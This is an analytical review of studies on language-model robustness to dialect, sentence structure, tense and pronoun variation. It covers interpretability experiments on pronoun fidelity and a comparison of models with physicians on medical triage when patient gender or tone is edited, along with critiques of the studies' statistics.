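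Dialects, unlike learners' English, follow their own rules. In African American English, "She is always studying" can become "She always studying" or "She always be studying". *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program that applies such rules to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English. The rules for Singaporean English changed nearly every question, so the results can be compared fairly with those for the originals. On these versions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.6% on BoolQ, from 97.7% to 96.1% on science exam questions and from 71.5% to 68.7% on MMLU. For African American English, it fell by between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

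The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is much higher because it covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. It therefore counts answers that became wrong but not those that became right, which can be misleading. On MMLU, Gemma 2B failed 21.6% of these questions when they were in Singaporean English, but its accuracy on all the questions was 34.1% in both versions, so it must have gained about as many right answers as it lost. With accuracy that low, many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses.

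Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. On the questions where it applied, each of three rules accounted for at least 45% of the drop in performance that the full dialect caused: using "it" for "there" in phrases like "there is a problem", leaving out "is" before a noun, and replacing "you" with "y'all". Dropping "the" rarely lowered performance. A developer could therefore start with a few constructions that several dialects share.

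Rule-based versions only approximate how people write. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on texts that speakers of African American English had written than on rule-based versions, so their own figures may understate the drop in performance. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports that models answered questions in African American English less accurately and explained their answers in simpler language.

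A model can be good at recognising a dialect without responding well to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted dialect features well (F1 of 0.91) when it could reason first. But when the models wrote the next turn of the conversation, they used fewer of these features than the speakers had, and Gemini with reasoning used the fewest. Identifying whole varieties seems to be harder than spotting individual features. In *DialectLLM* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled with this, and models did worst where the grammar differed most from standard American English.

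### A sentence pattern as a clue to the subject

A model may react to sentence structure, even when the meaning is the same, because certain structures go with certain subjects in its training data. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They describe a sentence's structure by its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If questions about geography often share one sequence, a model might treat the sequence itself as a sign that the answer is a country.

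Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from pairs of related things, such as Paris and France, or a book and its author. The pairs fell into 17 types of relation, and they gave each type its own sentence pattern. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2 on these examples and then tested them with five types of prompt. The table shows a prompt of each type for a place and its country, and the 7B model's scores. "Own pattern" means the pattern used for that relation in training, and "swapped pattern" means one used for another subject, such as artistic genres.

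| Prompt type | Example | Own pattern | Swapped pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with ..." | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonym | "Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to ..." | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonym | "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with ..." | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Disfluent | "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under ..." | 0.22 | 0.27 |
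| Paraphrase | "... a fundamental association exists between Paris and ..." | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The first four types keep the pattern, while the paraphrase keeps the meaning but breaks the pattern. The model gave the expected answer 90% of the time when the pattern was kept, even when antonyms replaced the original words, but only 75% of the time for the paraphrase. Swapping in another subject's pattern cut the score for exact wording from 0.92 to 0.51. The larger 13B model's score fell further, from 0.94 to 0.40. The pattern alone was not enough, since random words arranged in it produced the expected answer only 22% of the time.

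The large drop when the sentence pattern was swapped rules out memorised pairs, such as Paris and France, as the whole explanation. Shaib and colleagues argue that a model relying only on such pairs would have answered "France" whatever the sentence looked like.

There are two other reasons for caution. First, the researchers deliberately kept the sentences neutral, so the words don't indicate which relation is meant. "Paris has a fundamental association with ..." could end in "France", "the Seine" or "fashion". The pattern was often the only clue to the expected answer, and a person who had studied the same examples would probably have used it too. In one case the expected answer for the United Kingdom was "London", but with a swapped pattern the model answered "England", which is hard to call wrong. Second, the antonym sentence is a poor opposite, because lacking a detachment from something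 means being attached to it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence patterns when they help it predict the training data, but they will rarely help so much in ordinary data.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in existing models using FlanV2, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. FlanV2 has a fixed set of sentence patterns for each task. The tasks they tested included classifying the sentiment of tweets. For each item, they classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms and tested again. On sentiment, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on familiar patterns and 0.36 on unfamiliar ones, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 and 0.48, and GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another,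 Maverick scored 0.84 and 0.81, and Shaib and colleagues take the similarity of these two scores as a sign of memorisation.

This evidence is weaker than that from the training experiment. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will tend to do better on variants of prompts it got right than on variants of prompts it got wrong, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar patterns would appear even if patterns had no connection with subjects. GPT-4o mini's sentiment scores are also all close to multiples of an eighth or a ninth, which suggests that there were very few items behind each. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that reliance on sentence patterns can make a model's refusals of harmful requests less dependable.

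### Answers that fail to change

The antonym prompts expose excessive invariance, a fault in which the model's answer stays the same when the meaning of the prompt changes. Leidinger and colleagues were looking for the opposite fault, and in their tests, rewording a prompt without altering its meaning changed the answer. One of the sentiment prompts asked GPT-4o mini, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" The tweet was positive, so "negative" or "neutral" would have been correct. GPT-4o mini replied that the attitude was positive, as if "not" were missing. That answer is wrong, although the question is odd enough that some people might misread it too.

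An invariance test cannot detect that a model gives the same generic answer every time, even in free text. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which added irrelevant details to moral dilemmas, points out that such a model could be perfectly invariant.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on the same tasks in two ways. One test deleted a tenth of the prompt at each step, and the other reversed one pivotal word, such as a quantifier. When the prompt still contained a name that identified the task, the models passed 85% of the deletion tests on average but adapted to the reversed word only 54% of the time. When a neutral word replaced the name, they passed fewer deletion tests but adapted to the reversed word more often. With the name present, the models had apparently identified the task from it and solved the familiar version instead of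 the altered one. The deletion tests alone would have made these models look robust.

Attempts to correct a model can also make it excessively invariant, so that its answer stays the same when the meaning of the prompt changes. Model editing changes a stored fact by altering some of a model's weights. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux as English instead of French. These models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The edit had tied the answer to the name and the topic, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Testing the new fact only in paraphrases would not have revealed this.

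### How models represent tense

Studies of activations suggest that when models react oddly to tense, it isn't because they fail to register it. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represent tense and aspect. Aspect indicates whether an event is complete, ongoing or repeated, as in "she has driven" and "she is driving". Linear probes trained on the activations identified tense with an F1 of 1.0 and aspect with an F1 of 0.98. The directions for the two were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of 0.02), so the models appear to represent them separately.

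High probe scores show little about the model's processing, because the probes scored above 0.9 on the embeddings, before any processing had taken place. Words such as "will" and "drove" give the tense away. To find out whether the models use these directions, Klerings and colleagues added them to the activations while the models were writing. When the models could write any sentence, this produced the intended tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen, and the intended aspect in 66% and 51%. When they had to repeat or convert a given sentence, the success rate was between 18% and 73%. These figures are probably overestimates, because they are the best results from a search over many settings and the researchers used the models' own probes to judge success.

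Other grammatical knowledge also depends on identifiable parts of a model. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that disturbing a selected 1% of units lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on one test of grammar from 84.4 to 55.2, while disturbing a random 1% made almost no difference. On a second grammar test, disturbing the selected units lowered the score only from 81.2 to 77.5.

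None of this predicts whether a model's answer will stay the same when the grammar changes. Llama 3.1 8B represents tense almost perfectly, yet it lost 2.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues changed the sentence structure, slightly more than the average model. Their edits didn't change tense, so the two results don't conflict. But a model can represent a grammatical change accurately and still change its answer when it shouldn't.

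Research on activations helps to explain inconsistent behaviour in one case. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the current one. The first is to ask it. The second is to have it continue "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and note the year at which it switches from "was" to "is" or "will". In 13 models that had not been trained as assistants, the switch came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

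In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction in the activations controlled the choice of tense. When the researchers replaced the model's position along that direction with its position for a different year, the tense changed to match. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. The parts of the model involved seemed to depend on how they phrased the question.

If the year a model states and the tense of its verbs depend on different mechanisms, changing one may not change the other, and in tests it often did not. The researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 1B instructions stating the current year, and repeated this for each year from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verbs switched tense at that year only 1.7% of the time. Told that it was 2041, for example, it gave the year as 2041 but still switched from past to future at 2024. Nine newer models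 were also inconsistent. Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B always gave the right year, but their tenses matched it in only 53.3% and 1.1% of cases, and the 27B model was the best of the nine.

Altering the weights that link years to tenses moved the year at which the model switches tense to within six years of the target in all eight cases tested, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. A developer who updates a model's date and checks only by asking it what year it is would miss this mismatch. Comparing the stated year with the tense of the model's verbs would reveal it.

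## What happens when pronouns change, and what goes on inside the model?

In the sentence "The technician told the customer that she had completed the repair", "she" must be the technician, because technicians do repairs. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" doesn't change that. Coreference resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote a set of such sentences, the Winogender schemas. Each contains an occupation, a second person and a pronoun, and comes in versions that differ only in the pronoun. All three systems they tested were biased. For many occupations, a system was much more likely to link the occupation to pronouns of one gender.

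Tenney and colleagues used these sentences to show how LIT can expose such a bias. They selected the occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, then split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the occupation was the correct answer, their coreference model got 83% of the sentences right with a male pronoun and 37.5% with a female one. They don't give the number of sentences. If the same sentences appear with each pronoun, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 24 (20 and 9 right). Even with only 24 sentences, chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

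Splitting the results by correct answer was important because an average could hide most of the bias. A model that tends to link "she" to the customer will do badly when the technician is the right answer and well when the customer is. Rudinger and colleagues also warn that their sentences can reveal bias but can't prove that a system has none. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) later corrected faults in the sentences and added more object and possessive pronouns, such as "him" and "his". All the models tested did worse on object pronouns.

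### Reusing a pronoun that the text has given

A model that writes text must also choose pronouns itself. Take this example:

"The technician was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was hungry because she had skipped lunch. The technician promised that ___ would finish the repair by noon."

The right answer is "they", because the first sentence uses that pronoun for the technician. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) named this task pronoun fidelity in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* and built RUFF, a dataset of over five million short texts, for it. The dataset covers the 60 Winogender occupations and four sets of pronouns (he, she, they and xe). Up to five distractor sentences can appear between the introduction and the blank, all about a second person who always has a different pronoun. Two people each filled in 600 blanks, and both were right 99.8% of the time.

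The researchers tested 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For most models, they put each of the four pronouns in the blank and took the most probable version as the model's answer, so guessing would score 25%. With no introduction, the models tended to choose "he". With an introduction and no distractor, they did best on "he", significantly worse on "she", and worse still on "they" and "xe". "They" was not always easier than the much rarer "xe"; BERT-large, for example, scored 60% on "they" and 78% on "xe".

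Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Models that read from left to right, as most chat models do, got steadily worse with more distractors. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B scored 37%, while MosaicBERT, which has only 137 million parameters but reads the text in both directions, scored 87%.

Gautam and colleagues then sorted the errors by whether the model had repeated the distractor's pronoun or returned to the pronoun it had chosen for that occupation without any context. They left out cases where the two pronouns were the same. Between 74% and 93% of the remaining errors were of one kind or the other, and repetition was more common for most models.

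A high score on RUFF is weak evidence that a model keeps track of people, since the first pronoun in the text is always the right answer. Gautam and colleagues point out this shortcut themselves. Errors are more informative, because simply repeating the first pronoun would have avoided them.

### Do newer models do better?

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, whose accuracy fell by an average of about 20 percentage points after one distractor. The models chose between only "he", "she" and "they", so guessing would score 33%. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models. The last three columns break down the one-distractor results by correct pronoun.

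| Model | No distractor | One distractor | "He" | "She" | "They" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 | 62.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 98.8 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 88.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.4 | 43.2 | 90.5 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.2 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

Three of the models seem biased towards one pronoun. OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B choose "he" much too often, and Llama 3.1 8B chooses "they" too often. The old order of difficulty, with "he" easiest and "they" hardest, therefore no longer holds for every model.

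The average loss of 20 points may understate the distractors' effect, because accuracy fell furthest on possessive pronouns for six of the ten models, and the sample with distractors seems to contain few of them. The percentages are consistent with two samples of 500 texts, with 150 possessives in the sample without distractors and only 20 in the sample with them. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy did not fall on subject pronouns (97.8% without a distractor, 100% with one), but it fell from 92.9% to 69.6% on object pronouns and from 88% to 15% on possessives, though that 15% is only three texts out of 20. Testing this model only with "he", "she" and "they" as subjects would have missed these losses.

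Training a model to reason step by step somewhat improves its handling of pronouns. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compares six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 outputs of its reasoning model R1, three quarters of them about mathematics, code and logic. The extra training raised accuracy by a relative 31% on average across three tests of coreference and three of pronoun fidelity. Most of the retrained models still scored only slightly above chance on the tests with two people, and a distractor still lowered their scores.

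Much of the gain may have come from learning to follow instructions. Five of the six original models had no instruction training, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, improved by 68%. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, already had instruction training and got worse on two of the three fidelity tests. Ordinary instruction training improved the Qwen models' pronoun fidelity more than training on R1's outputs did. Gautam also read the reasoning given for 116 answers that changed from wrong to right and found it plausible in 78% of cases, though a model may write plausible reasoning without relying on it. All of these models are well behind today's best models, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

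### Neopronouns

Neopronouns are newer pronouns, such as "xe" and "ze", that some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". Testing a model on them shows whether it can use a pronoun it has rarely seen. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) gave models statements such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a blank. The models chose among 11 sets of pronouns, so guessing would score 9%. They were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Putting up to 20 solved examples in the prompt raised the neopronoun score to at most 64.7%. Rarity probably explains part of the problem, since masculine pronouns were 220 times as common as the forms of "xe" in one large collection of training text.

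In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models on the same 11 pronoun sets. Each model continued a text, and its score was the share of pronouns in the continuation that came from the set used in the prompt. Averaged over all 11 sets, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 75%, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-2 22%. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.7%, because the task is different and the averages include "he", "she" and "they". A model also scores lower if it avoids pronouns, even though repeating a person's name doesn't misgender them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low partly because almost half of its continuations contained no pronouns.

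No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. However, most models' accuracy hardly changed when Shan and colleagues swapped the pronouns in 100 mathematics problems. A model can usually solve such problems without using the pronoun, so the result may not hold for medical or hiring texts, where the model might treat gender as relevant.

### Rewriting natural texts

RUFF's sentences come from templates, but 100 people wrote the 640 short texts in *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026). Each text is about a person identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier. If the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of the rewrites. If it used "they" or no pronoun, they often introduced a gendered one. These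 additions followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and "he" was more common for neutral terms such as "healthcare worker".

Some of these cases are debatable. In one text, a colleague writes that "Mrs. Thompson's got the plans all sorted" and then refers to her as "they". GPT-4o changed "they" to "she", except inside a quotation. Kotek and colleagues count this as misgendering, but many human editors would take "Mrs." as a reason to write "she". Errors were most common with titles and family terms, so such conflicts may account for much of the total. In a clearer case, a text about a social worker included no pronoun or title, but Gemini referred to the social worker as "her" and "the nice lady".

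Singular "they" can also lead a model to change the facts. One writer had met "Mr. Jackson next door" and added "They seem fine". In Gemini's version, the writer had met "the Jacksons".

### When the noun gives the answer

German can be used to test whether distractors work by making a model forget the right pronoun. A female vet is "die Tierärztin" and a male vet is "der Tierarzt", so in "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work weekends") the noun shows that the answer is "sie". *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on sentences like this. The models were almost perfect on "er" and "sie" (he and she) even when the text hadn't yet used the pronoun. On the neopronouns "xier" and "en", which go with gender-neutral nouns, they scored close to zero unless the text had already used the pronoun.

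Adding one or more sentences about a second person still lowered accuracy sharply, even for "er" and "sie". Most of the errors repeated the second person's pronoun (83% to 95% for the model GBERT-base, depending on the number of added sentences). The recent pronoun must often be displacing the correct one. Forgetting can't be the main reason for the errors, since the noun beside the blank is enough to find the answer.

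### Three possible mechanisms

Trinley and colleagues looked for this competition inside the English models. They proposed three mechanisms, each of which would give a different answer in the technician example:

- **Binding:** the model links the technician to "they" in the first sentence and later retrieves the pair. It answers "they".
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun. It answers "she".
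- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians. It answers "he".

A model's answer can show which mechanism determined it, but not whether the others were also active. If the customer's pronoun had been "he", the answer "he" would not even show whether the model had repeated the most recent pronoun or followed a gender stereotype.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, which starts with a hypothesis and tests it by changing the model's activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to find features without a particular hypothesis. The method needs two inputs, a base and a source. The base could be the technician example, and the source could be "The technician was tired because she had slept badly. The technician promised that ___ would finish the repair by noon." The researchers run the model on both, replace part of the base's activations at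 one layer with the matching part of the source's, and let the model finish. The answer should become "he" if the replaced part carries the stereotype, and "she" if it carries the binding or the latest pronoun.

Choosing what to replace is the hard part, because a concept is usually spread over many numbers. The method therefore learns a rotation, which describes the same activations along new axes, and swaps the values along some of those axes. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the base and (2, 6) for the source, and the concept depended on their sum. The base has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, while the source has a sum of 8 and a difference of −4. Combining the source's sum with the base's difference gives (5, 3), which has the source's sum even though neither number appears in the source.

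In general, with *h*₁ for the base's activations, *h*₂ for the source's and *R* for the rotation, the new activations are

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹((1 − *m*) × *Rh*₁ + *m* × *Rh*₂)

Here *m* is a list with a 1 for each axis to swap and a 0 for each axis to keep, and × multiplies the lists entry by entry. Training adjusts *R* and *m* to make the model's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. The researchers trained on 80% of the pairs and evaluated on the rest. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the swap produces the predicted pronoun. Choosing a pronoun at random would give an accuracy of 0.33.

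Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 pairs each to separate the mechanisms. In every dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source and the third predicts a different one, as stereotype does in the example above. The table shows each mechanism's accuracy on the dataset meant to isolate it.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
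| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the values are well above 0.33, so each model contains activations that can push the answer in the predicted direction. The stereotype result needs more caution. The researchers defined a stereotype as the pronoun a model prefers for an occupation without context. For OLMo 2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that pronoun was "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and receptionist. A swap that made Qwen answer "he" every time would confirm the hypothesis perfectly, even if the swap's effect had nothing to do with occupations. Qwen's 0.95 may reflect only its general preference for "he".

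It is also doubtful that there are three separate mechanisms. When Trinley and colleagues trained a new rotation for each mechanism on each dataset, the three rotations often scored about equally well on the same data. They therefore also tested each rotation on datasets it had not been trained for. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the recency rotation scored 0.90 on the dataset that isolates recency and 0.53 on the one that isolates stereotype. The binding rotation scored 0.32 and 0.94 on the same two datasets, and the stereotype rotation scored 0.39 and 0.81. Because the binding and stereotype rotations both score low on the first dataset and high on the second, Trinley and colleagues describe them as one overlapping subspace. There is good evidence that recency is a distinct mechanism, but only weak evidence that binding and stereotype are separate from each other.

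### Do the three mechanisms explain the answers?

A swap can show that a mechanism is able to change the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it. To estimate this, the researchers combined the mechanisms in a small statistical model. If binding predicts pronoun *g*, recency predicts *r* and stereotype predicts *s*, each candidate pronoun *a* gets the score

score(*a*) = *w*[binding] (if *a* = *g*) + *w*[recency, *r*] (if *a* = *r*) + *w*[stereotype, *s*] (if *a* = *s*)

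where a term counts only if its condition holds. The statistical model converts the scores to probabilities and compares them with the language model's own probabilities for "he", "she" and "they". The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical sets of probabilities and 0 for sets with no overlap. Across ten language models, the similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour.

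That conclusion is too strong, because a poor prediction can also score above 0.9. Suppose a language model gives "he" a probability of 60% and the other two pronouns 20% each. A prediction that all three are equally likely has a similarity of about 0.95. A prediction that wrongly gives "she" 60% and the others 20% each still scores about 0.85.

Mixtures with fewer mechanisms also did well. The table shows the results over the ten models.

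| Mechanisms included | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.96 | 0.915–0.995 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.96 | 0.915–0.994 |
| Binding and stereotype | 0.95 | 0.871–0.991 |
| Binding and recency | 0.94 | 0.859–0.987 |
| Stereotype only | 0.94 | 0.870–0.991 |
| Recency only | 0.94 | 0.856–0.985 |
| Binding only | 0.89 | 0.700–0.980 |

With one mechanism removed, 28 of the 30 results were still above 0.9. A single mechanism averaged at least 0.89. A better baseline would be a mixture based only on which pronoun each model favours, but the researchers do not report one. For OLMo 2 13B, binding alone (0.959) did better than all three mechanisms together (0.953). The full mixture could have matched binding alone by setting the other weights to zero, so its fit must have been imperfect.

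Removing binding from the mixture made almost no difference on average, and the researchers infer that binding contributes little. But the comparison favours the other two mechanisms, recency and stereotype. Each has three weights, one for every pronoun, so it can also fit a model's general preference for "he" or "they", while binding has only one weight. The probabilities also came from runs in which the researchers had replaced all the activations at one layer and position with those from another input, so the mixture may not describe how a model ordinarily answers.

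The ordinary answers suggest that at least one model retains the original pronoun. With one distractor, Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered "they" 83.5% of the time. It must have used the first sentence to do this. Recency and stereotype would both have given the wrong answer, since the latest pronoun in those texts was "he" or "she" and the model's stereotype was never "they" for any occupation. The model also did about as well on "he" and "she", so a general preference for "they" can't explain the result. It could have either linked the pronoun to the technician or returned the first pronoun in the text. RUFF can't distinguish these explanations because the person in question always comes first, but a version with the customer's sentence first would help.

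### Switching off attention heads

In the last experiment, Trinley and colleagues searched for two kinds of attention head that carry pronoun information. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current position in a model. The first kind retrieves the technician together with a pronoun, which would serve both binding and stereotype, and the second copies the latest pronoun. They ranked the heads by their effect on the probability of a pronoun, then set the output of the highest-ranked ones to zero and measured accuracy on 50 new texts.

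Switching off heads of the first kind usually lowered accuracy a lot, from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo 2 1B (11 heads) and from 0.88 to 0.30 in Qwen 2.5 7B (29 heads). Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 0.07. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its accuracy fell by only 0.04 whether the heads were of the first kind or random.

Switching off the heads that copy the latest pronoun gave mixed results. OLMo 2 1B's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.44, but only after the researchers had switched off 72 heads. In Qwen 2.5 7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 (from 23 to 45 correct answers out of 50). The 95% intervals, about 0.33 to 0.60 and 0.79 to 0.96, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers think the model had represented the correct pronoun all along and could use it once the copying head no longer competed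 with it.

The paper's example casts some doubt on this interpretation. In the unaltered text printed for this test, the customer's sentence comes first, so the latest pronoun is the technician's. Switching off a head that repeats the latest pronoun should then lower accuracy, not raise it. The paper may have printed the two versions of the example in the wrong order, but then Qwen's starting accuracy of 0.46 would be puzzling, because it was 0.88 on texts of the same form in the first test. Some other figures are also wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper gives the rise from 0.48 to 0.76 as 0.40, although the difference is 0.28.

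If the result for Qwen holds up, it offers a way to tell whether a model that answers wrongly has lost the correct pronoun or still represents it but outputs another. RUFF alone can't distinguish the two. If the pronoun is lost, a developer would have to improve how the model keeps track of people, but if it is still represented, weakening one head might be enough. Activation swaps could also help with the errors that Gautam and colleagues had to leave out because the distractor's pronoun matched the stereotype. So far the internal evidence covers only three pronouns, at most one distractor and models whose weights are public.

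## Do gender and tone edits change medical and hiring decisions?

A patient may ask a chatbot whether their symptoms mean they should stay at home, see a doctor or have tests. Doctors call this decision triage. The advice should usually stay the same if only the patient's gender or tone changes. But doctors may react to such changes too, so a fair test has to give doctors the same edited texts as the models. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians this way in *Sense and Sensitivity*.

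They collected 1,954 cases from four sources. Two contain messages in a patient's voice: posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and questions from cancer patients with a summary of their records. The other two contain exam-style case descriptions. GPT-4o then wrote up to four edited versions of each case:

- **Gender swapped:** "28F" becomes "28M", and "she" becomes "he".
- **Gender removed:** "a 66-year-old male" becomes "a 66-year-old patient".
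- **Emotional:** "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" becomes "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".
- **Hesitant:** "Should I be worried?!" becomes "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

With the originals, this made 6,232 scenarios. A program had excluded cases containing words such as "pregnancy" or "prostate" from the gender edits. The tone edits covered only the two sets of patient messages.

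For each scenario, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needs a test, referral or other medical resource. The physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each one, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the physicians' majority answer to the original version as correct.

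GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the originals and the physicians scored 90.5%. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the patient messages only, so that all four edits apply to the same cases. It combines the two sets, weighted by size.

| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Emotional | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.6% | −4.0 | −4.8 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
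| GPT-4o | 90.1% | −5.2 | −8.5 | −10.1 | −8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | −7.0 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.7% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −15.9 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 75.8% | −13.2 | −15.6 | −13.0 | −13.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.7% | +0.7 | −1.6 | −3.6 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek lost more accuracy than the physicians after every edit. Llama lost about as much as the physicians when the tone was emotional. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, was the most stable, but its accuracy was low to begin with. It scored 74.2% across all four sources, while a program that always gave the more common answer would score about 84% and be unaffected by the edits.

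Tone edits affected GPT-4o and Qwen more than gender edits did, though the difference is smaller than the paper's main results suggest. Only the patient messages received tone edits, and these messages seem to be harder to judge consistently after any edit. The gender edits lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 3.4 points across all four sources, but by nearly seven on the patient messages alone.

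The physicians' losses are probably too high. A physician's own vote counts towards the majority that defines the right answer on the original version, but not on an edited version, because different physicians read it. Suppose each physician independently gives the best answer 90% of the time. A physician will then agree with a majority that includes their own vote 91% of the time, but with the majority of three other physicians only 88% of the time. Their measured accuracy would fall by three points even if the edit had no effect.

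Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. In one case, a patient with stomach pain wrote "it seems I might have" instead of "it seems I have". All five models recommended a test or another resource for the edited message, though none did for the original. The physicians saw no need for one in either version. Hesitant wording could also have the opposite effect. When a cancer patient reported "some difficulty swallowing" instead of "difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests. The physicians recommended both for each version.

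### Cases where the physicians' decision stayed the same

An edit may change the right answer by accident, as in many of the faulty tests described earlier. For example, a patient described as having only "some" difficulty swallowing might really be less ill. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. This filter, applied separately to each question and edit, removed between 9% and 27% of the cases.

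On the remaining cases, averaged over all edits and questions, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. (The paper gives DeepSeek's loss on the question about visits as 12.5 points, but its detailed results and its overall average both point to 22.5.)

This is good evidence that altered cases can't explain the whole effect, especially for Qwen and DeepSeek, whose losses hardly shrank. For GPT-4o, they may explain much of it. GPT-4o's average loss of 3.6 points combines losses of 1.4 and 2.1 points from the gender edits with 5.4 points from each tone edit. Before the restriction, GPT-4o had lost 10.1 points with the emotional tone, so nearly half of that loss came from cases where the physicians' majority had also changed.

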